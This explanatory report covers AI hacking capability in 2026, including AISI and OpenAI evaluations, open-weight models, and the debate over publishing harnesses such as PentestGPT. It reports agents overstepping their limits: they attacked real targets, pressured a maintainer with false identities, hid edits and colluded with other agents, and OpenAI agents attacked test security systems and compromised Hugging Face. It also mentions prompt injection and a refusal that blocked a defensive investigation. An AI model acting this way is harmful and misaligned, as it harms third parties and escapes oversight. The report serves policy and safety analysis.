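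There has been little testing of whether models can spot decoys or keep to a plan for weeks, the other barriers in the v2 paper. None of the simulated networks had staff who could respond to an attack or lay decoys, and the typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted hours or a couple of days.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called Critical for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

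OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known flaw and must write an exploit for it. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities. In separate tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

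These findings cover only a few pieces of software, so they are weak public evidence for the "many" systems in the first condition. The second condition has better support. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards Zero Energy as evidence that the models can carry out a new attack on a hardened target, though the target was simulated and unmonitored.

Both conditions describe capability, but how much a criminal gains also depends on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and reserves the most advanced cyber functions for approved users. An attacker with an ordinary account therefore gets less help than the test results suggest. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how much the model helps attackers either, because a determined attacker can try many times,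 and the answers the model does give may vary greatly in usefulness.

### Who stands to gain

Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards by running an open-weight model on their own computers. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

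Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. A full run on the simulated network with DeepSeek cost about $1.19 at the developer's listed prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the Opus models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, so its low cost partly reflects its weaker performance.

The gap may widen again, because AISI measured it before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a candidate to match them, and AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models.

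The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, forecast how much AI would help different types of attacker. It expected only the most capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. Novice criminals, hackers for hire and activists would gain "from a low base", largely because skilled criminals would sell them AI tools as a service.

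The NCSC forecast that AI would mostly make existing methods faster and more common. It was especially concerned about known flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further, leaving organisations that patch slowly more exposed. The NCSC also expected a growing divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a larger number that do not.

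The NCSC predicted that fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Zero Energy removes much of the reason for believing this, although a simulated network cannot prove it wrong. The NCSC has since changed its tone, titling its response to the AISI results *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

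The NCSC forecast does not mention PentestGPT. Neither do AISI's accounts of Mythos Preview, the pace of progress, and open-weight models, or OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and its release summary for the model, *Safety overview* (2026).

### Attacks and accidents in the real world

Reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the misuse of their models show more directly what attackers do. Happe and colleagues reviewed these reports and found that attackers mainly used models to speed up familiar work: gathering information, writing and debugging malicious software, and composing deceptive messages. Entirely new attacks were rare. This is evidence that models save attackers time and labour, but the reports cover only the misuse that the companies detected on their own services.

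The same paper describes JadePuffer (July 2026) as the first documented ransomware operation that a model carried out entirely by itself. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals had run such operations for years without AI, so the likely gain for attackers is that they need fewer skilled people. One case cannot show how large that gain is.

Models have also attacked real targets when nobody intended it. In July 2026, AISI staff gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. They let the agents use the open internet to download tools, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and did not tell the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the challenge was unsolvable within its intended limits.

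According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the activity came from one sustained effort. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

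The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. The accident showed that an alert person can still stop a capable agent, which the planned tests could not show because their simulated networks contained nobody who could become suspicious. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow.

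OpenAI had a related accident, known as the Hugging Face incident after the company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of developing exploits, compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, then built a follow-up test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

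Using a different test, however, AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because a model may avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and take another. OpenAI acknowledged in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

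AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests after its own accident. It resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, as described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Astra models had no internet access when they attacked Zero Energy.

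## Whether to publish AI hacking tools

Deng and his coauthors address misuse in a single paragraph of the 2024 paper. They write that PentestGPT can greatly improve security by finding vulnerabilities, but that people could also misuse it. To reduce this risk, they promote ethical guidelines, work with cybersecurity communities, and have added monitoring modules that track how people use the program. They do not describe the guidelines or explain what they would do if the monitoring detected an attack. In the same discussion, they mention working around some models' refusals to produce hacking content.

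### What monitoring can do

PentestGPT's licence gives its developers little power over users. The program is released under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. In the README, the introductory page of the code repository, the developers say that the tool is only for education and authorised testing and that they do not condone illegal use, but the licence does not make this a condition of use.

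By default, the program sends anonymous data to the developers through Langfuse, a service that records how AI applications run. The data cover the type of target, the length of the session, whether it finished, which tools ran, and whether the agent found a hidden string. A user can turn off this reporting with a single command-line option or setting, and anyone who can edit the code can remove it.

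Leaving it on would not reveal much either. The developers say they never collect passwords or the output of commands, and their list of what they do collect does not include the target's address. An authorised test and a crime could therefore produce the same record. The developers say they collect the data to improve the tool, and they do not mention catching misuse.

If monitoring were detailed enough to expose a criminal, it would also show the developers what honest users had found, and professional testers usually have to keep their clients' weaknesses secret. Help Net Security advises testers to check what the program transmits before they use it on a client.

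Model companies are better placed to notice an attack. The new version works through Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which require users to log in. The companies can monitor requests and suspend accounts even if a user has removed PentestGPT's own monitoring. But the older interactive mode also accepts models that run on the user's own computer, where no company can see the requests.

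In 2024, the team considered human involvement vital, mainly because a person could catch the model's errors. The PentestGPT website now advertises an agent that works from reconnaissance to finding the hidden string "with minimal human intervention". Happe and colleagues point out that human approval guards against accidents but not crime, because a malicious user can approve the attack. Removing the person therefore makes an honest tester's agent more likely to damage a system or stray outside the agreed targets, but makes little difference to a criminal's intentions.

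The February 2026 paper on PentestGPT v2 has no ethics section. Deng and colleagues promise to release the code, tool connections and evaluation scripts so that others can reproduce their results. They justify automation by the shortage of security workers, which the professional association ISC2 puts at 4.7 million worldwide. They do not consider misuse when they discuss limitations, although v2 is far more capable than the program that came with the 2024 warning. They write that v2's competition results suggest "readiness for deployment on typical enterprise targets", which would be as useful to an intruder as to a tester.

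Deng says the purpose of attacking systems autonomously is scalable security testing. Mayoral-Vilches, who coauthored the first PentestGPT paper but not the second, has kept people more closely involved, for example in the open-source toolkit CAI.

### The case for release

Most researchers in the field publish their code. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 15 prototypes, including PentestGPT. The developers of 13 had mentioned ethics, and the developers of 10 had released their code. Happe and Cito had a stake in the question, since they had written three of the papers and released the code for all three.

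The developers shared the basic aim of making penetration tests, which are important but expensive, affordable for more organisations by having an agent do part of the work. For nine of the 15 prototypes, the developers also argued that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI.

Making flaws easier to find helps only if someone has time to fix them. Happe and colleagues describe what happened to cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, and about 15% of the reports were valid. In 2025, AI-generated reports flooded in and the valid share fell to 5%, so the project stopped paying in early 2026. The reports have since become much better, but the maintainers now spend hours a day reading them.

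Mozilla, which has more staff, did better. It recorded 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 fixes in a single release.

Another argument for release is that open code helps other researchers reproduce results and build on the work. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Cybench benchmark of hacking exercises, concede that publishing code does not guarantee that others can reproduce a result. But in a passage that Happe and Cito quote, they argue that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility". Deng warned that PentestGPT's full results were hard to reproduce, but because its code was public, other groups could test it with newer models and compare their own systems with it.

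Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier arguments that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because criminals can get equivalent tools on black markets. Criminals may not need a black market for AI agents, since Fang and colleagues' website-hacking agent was so short that a competent programmer could quickly write a replacement.

### The case for withholding

Fang and colleagues nevertheless described only their overall method and withheld the detailed steps needed to reproduce their attacks, because they judged that the potential harm of a public release outweighed the benefits. They presented withholding such details as normal practice in cybersecurity, which gives people time to protect themselves.

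Happe and Cito saw the tradition differently, arguing in 2025 that researchers could publish AI harnesses as they do other general security tools. Security professionals routinely publish such tools, including sqlmap, which automates one type of attack on databases. Researchers who find a specific flaw usually give the product's maker time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, for example, allows 90 days for a fix and another 30 before it publishes the details. Happe and Cito reasoned that a harness doesn't require this delay because it is not an exploit for any one product. They accepted that an agent acting alone could do more damage, but thought this was a reason to keep a person involved rather than keep the tool secret.

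Fang and colleagues' own results also suggest that keeping a harness secret achieves little. Their website-hacking agent worked with GPT-4 but hardly at all with weaker models, so most of its ability came from the model. Withholding the harness does hinder people who could not write one themselves, and they have the most to gain from a ready-made tool. But that protection has weakened because coding agents can now write much of the software for them.

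The developers of three prototypes offered a different reassurance, saying their systems were not yet good enough for real attacks. Happe and Cito found that such statements did not always match the results. For example, Singer and colleagues wrote that their system, Incalmo, could do only limited harm because it had just five exploits. But they reported that models using it fully completed attacks on 5 of 10 test networks and at least partly succeeded on 9.

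### Why agents may need different rules

By 2026, Happe and Cito had become more worried. In a paper with Jasmin Wachter of the University of Klagenfurt, Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from older hacking tools in three ways at once: their behaviour is hard to predict, the damage they can do is open-ended, and far more people can use them.

A conventional scanner gives much the same result each time, but a model may take different steps on each run and then give a false reason for what it did. The possible damage is open-ended because an agent pursues a general goal with many tools, whereas a traditional exploit targets one flaw. Hidden instructions on a website could also make a visiting agent attack someone else. Hackers once needed long training, which usually included some professional ethics, but a beginner can now pay per use for a model.

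Some older tools had one of these properties, but other limits kept the risk down. Metasploit, a collection of exploits, made hacking easier for less skilled people, but its developers chose what to include and its users chose the targets. Happe and colleagues argue that such limits are no longer enough when all three properties change together.

This makes it harder to release a tool responsibly. A researcher with an exploit for one product can warn its maker before publishing, but the developer of an agent that looks for flaws by itself does not know whom to warn. Safeguards may also fail after release. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds good safeguards into an agent, and a user who then connects a stronger model that gets around them. They doubt that the developer deserves blame if nobody could have foreseen this.

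PentestGPT's capabilities have already changed in a similar way, though not necessarily its safeguards. The original design broke into more of the benchmark machines after researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Such improvements are now foreseeable, so developers should judge a harness by what it might do with next year's models as well as today's.

Happe and colleagues conclude that agents favour attackers in the short term, although wider access to testing may eventually help defenders. They cite a study of malicious bug reports, which attackers can use to introduce new flaws into software. In that study, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences caught only about 62% of the attempts. But this is only one type of attack, and the Firefox figures in the same paper show a large gain for defenders. The conclusion that attackers have the advantage is reasonable,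 but nobody has measured the overall balance.

Their recommendations stop well short of a ban on publishing. They ask researchers to:

- put defence first, and place attack components behind access controls;
- keep a person in charge whenever an agent works outside a contained test environment;
- log what the agent does, and test it with at least two models;
- publish a safety review that covers what the harness should refuse to do, what it cannot reliably refuse, and how others might modify it.

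They also want journals and conferences to require an assessment of possible misuse. The PentestGPT v2 paper would not meet that requirement as it stands.

The access controls are the clearest change from 2025, when Happe and Cito treated a harness as an ordinary security tool that researchers could release. The 2026 paper also raises the possibility of restricting models and tools until defenders are better prepared, but it still supports open-weight models for defensive use. Its firmest advice on withholding is that companies should keep models with offensive capabilities closed and offer them only to customers whose identity they have checked.

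### The attack on Thailand's finance ministry

Happe and colleagues write that someone used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. They cite a July 2026 report by the security news site BleepingComputer, which identifies the tool in its headline as the Hermes AI agent. They do not connect the attack with PentestGPT.

The attack undermines the claim that openly available agents are too weak to cause real harm. It is weaker evidence that researchers should keep their harnesses secret. Judging that would require knowing whether the attacker could have succeeded with conventional tools or a homemade harness, how much the model contributed, and whether the harness was built for hacking at all. General-purpose agents can also run hacking tools, and publication rules for penetration-testing research would not cover them.

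Attackers can also choose between models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models in attacks on Asian organisations. Restrictions on American models would not have prevented this.

### Vetting users instead

Governments have struggled to control hacking tools by law. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added intrusion software to their list of controlled exports. Researchers and companies objected that this would obstruct routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. Happe and colleagues recount that the United States declined to implement the original wording and that negotiators later narrowed it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Happe and colleagues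 warn that releasing an agent under an open-source licence might end the exemption.

An alternative, known as structured access, is to control who can use the strongest models. A company keeps a model on its own servers, checks who is using it, and monitors what they do. It can also withdraw access later, which a developer who publishes code cannot do once others have copied it.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after reporting that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. OpenAI also reserves Astra's most advanced cyber functions for approved users.

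This kind of vetting existed before AI agents. Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, to imitate attackers who stay hidden inside a network. Happe and Cito note that sellers of such software often check buyers' backgrounds, but anyone can download open-source alternatives such as Mythic and Havoc.

Open-weight models weaken vetted access in the same way, especially because public harnesses can run on them. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, vetting gives defenders a few months' head start. Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview shows that this can be valuable, but organisations that patch slowly or cannot get access will benefit much less.

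Vetting also gives a few companies and governments a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Happe and colleagues point out that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. They recommend public funding for models trained elsewhere.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.
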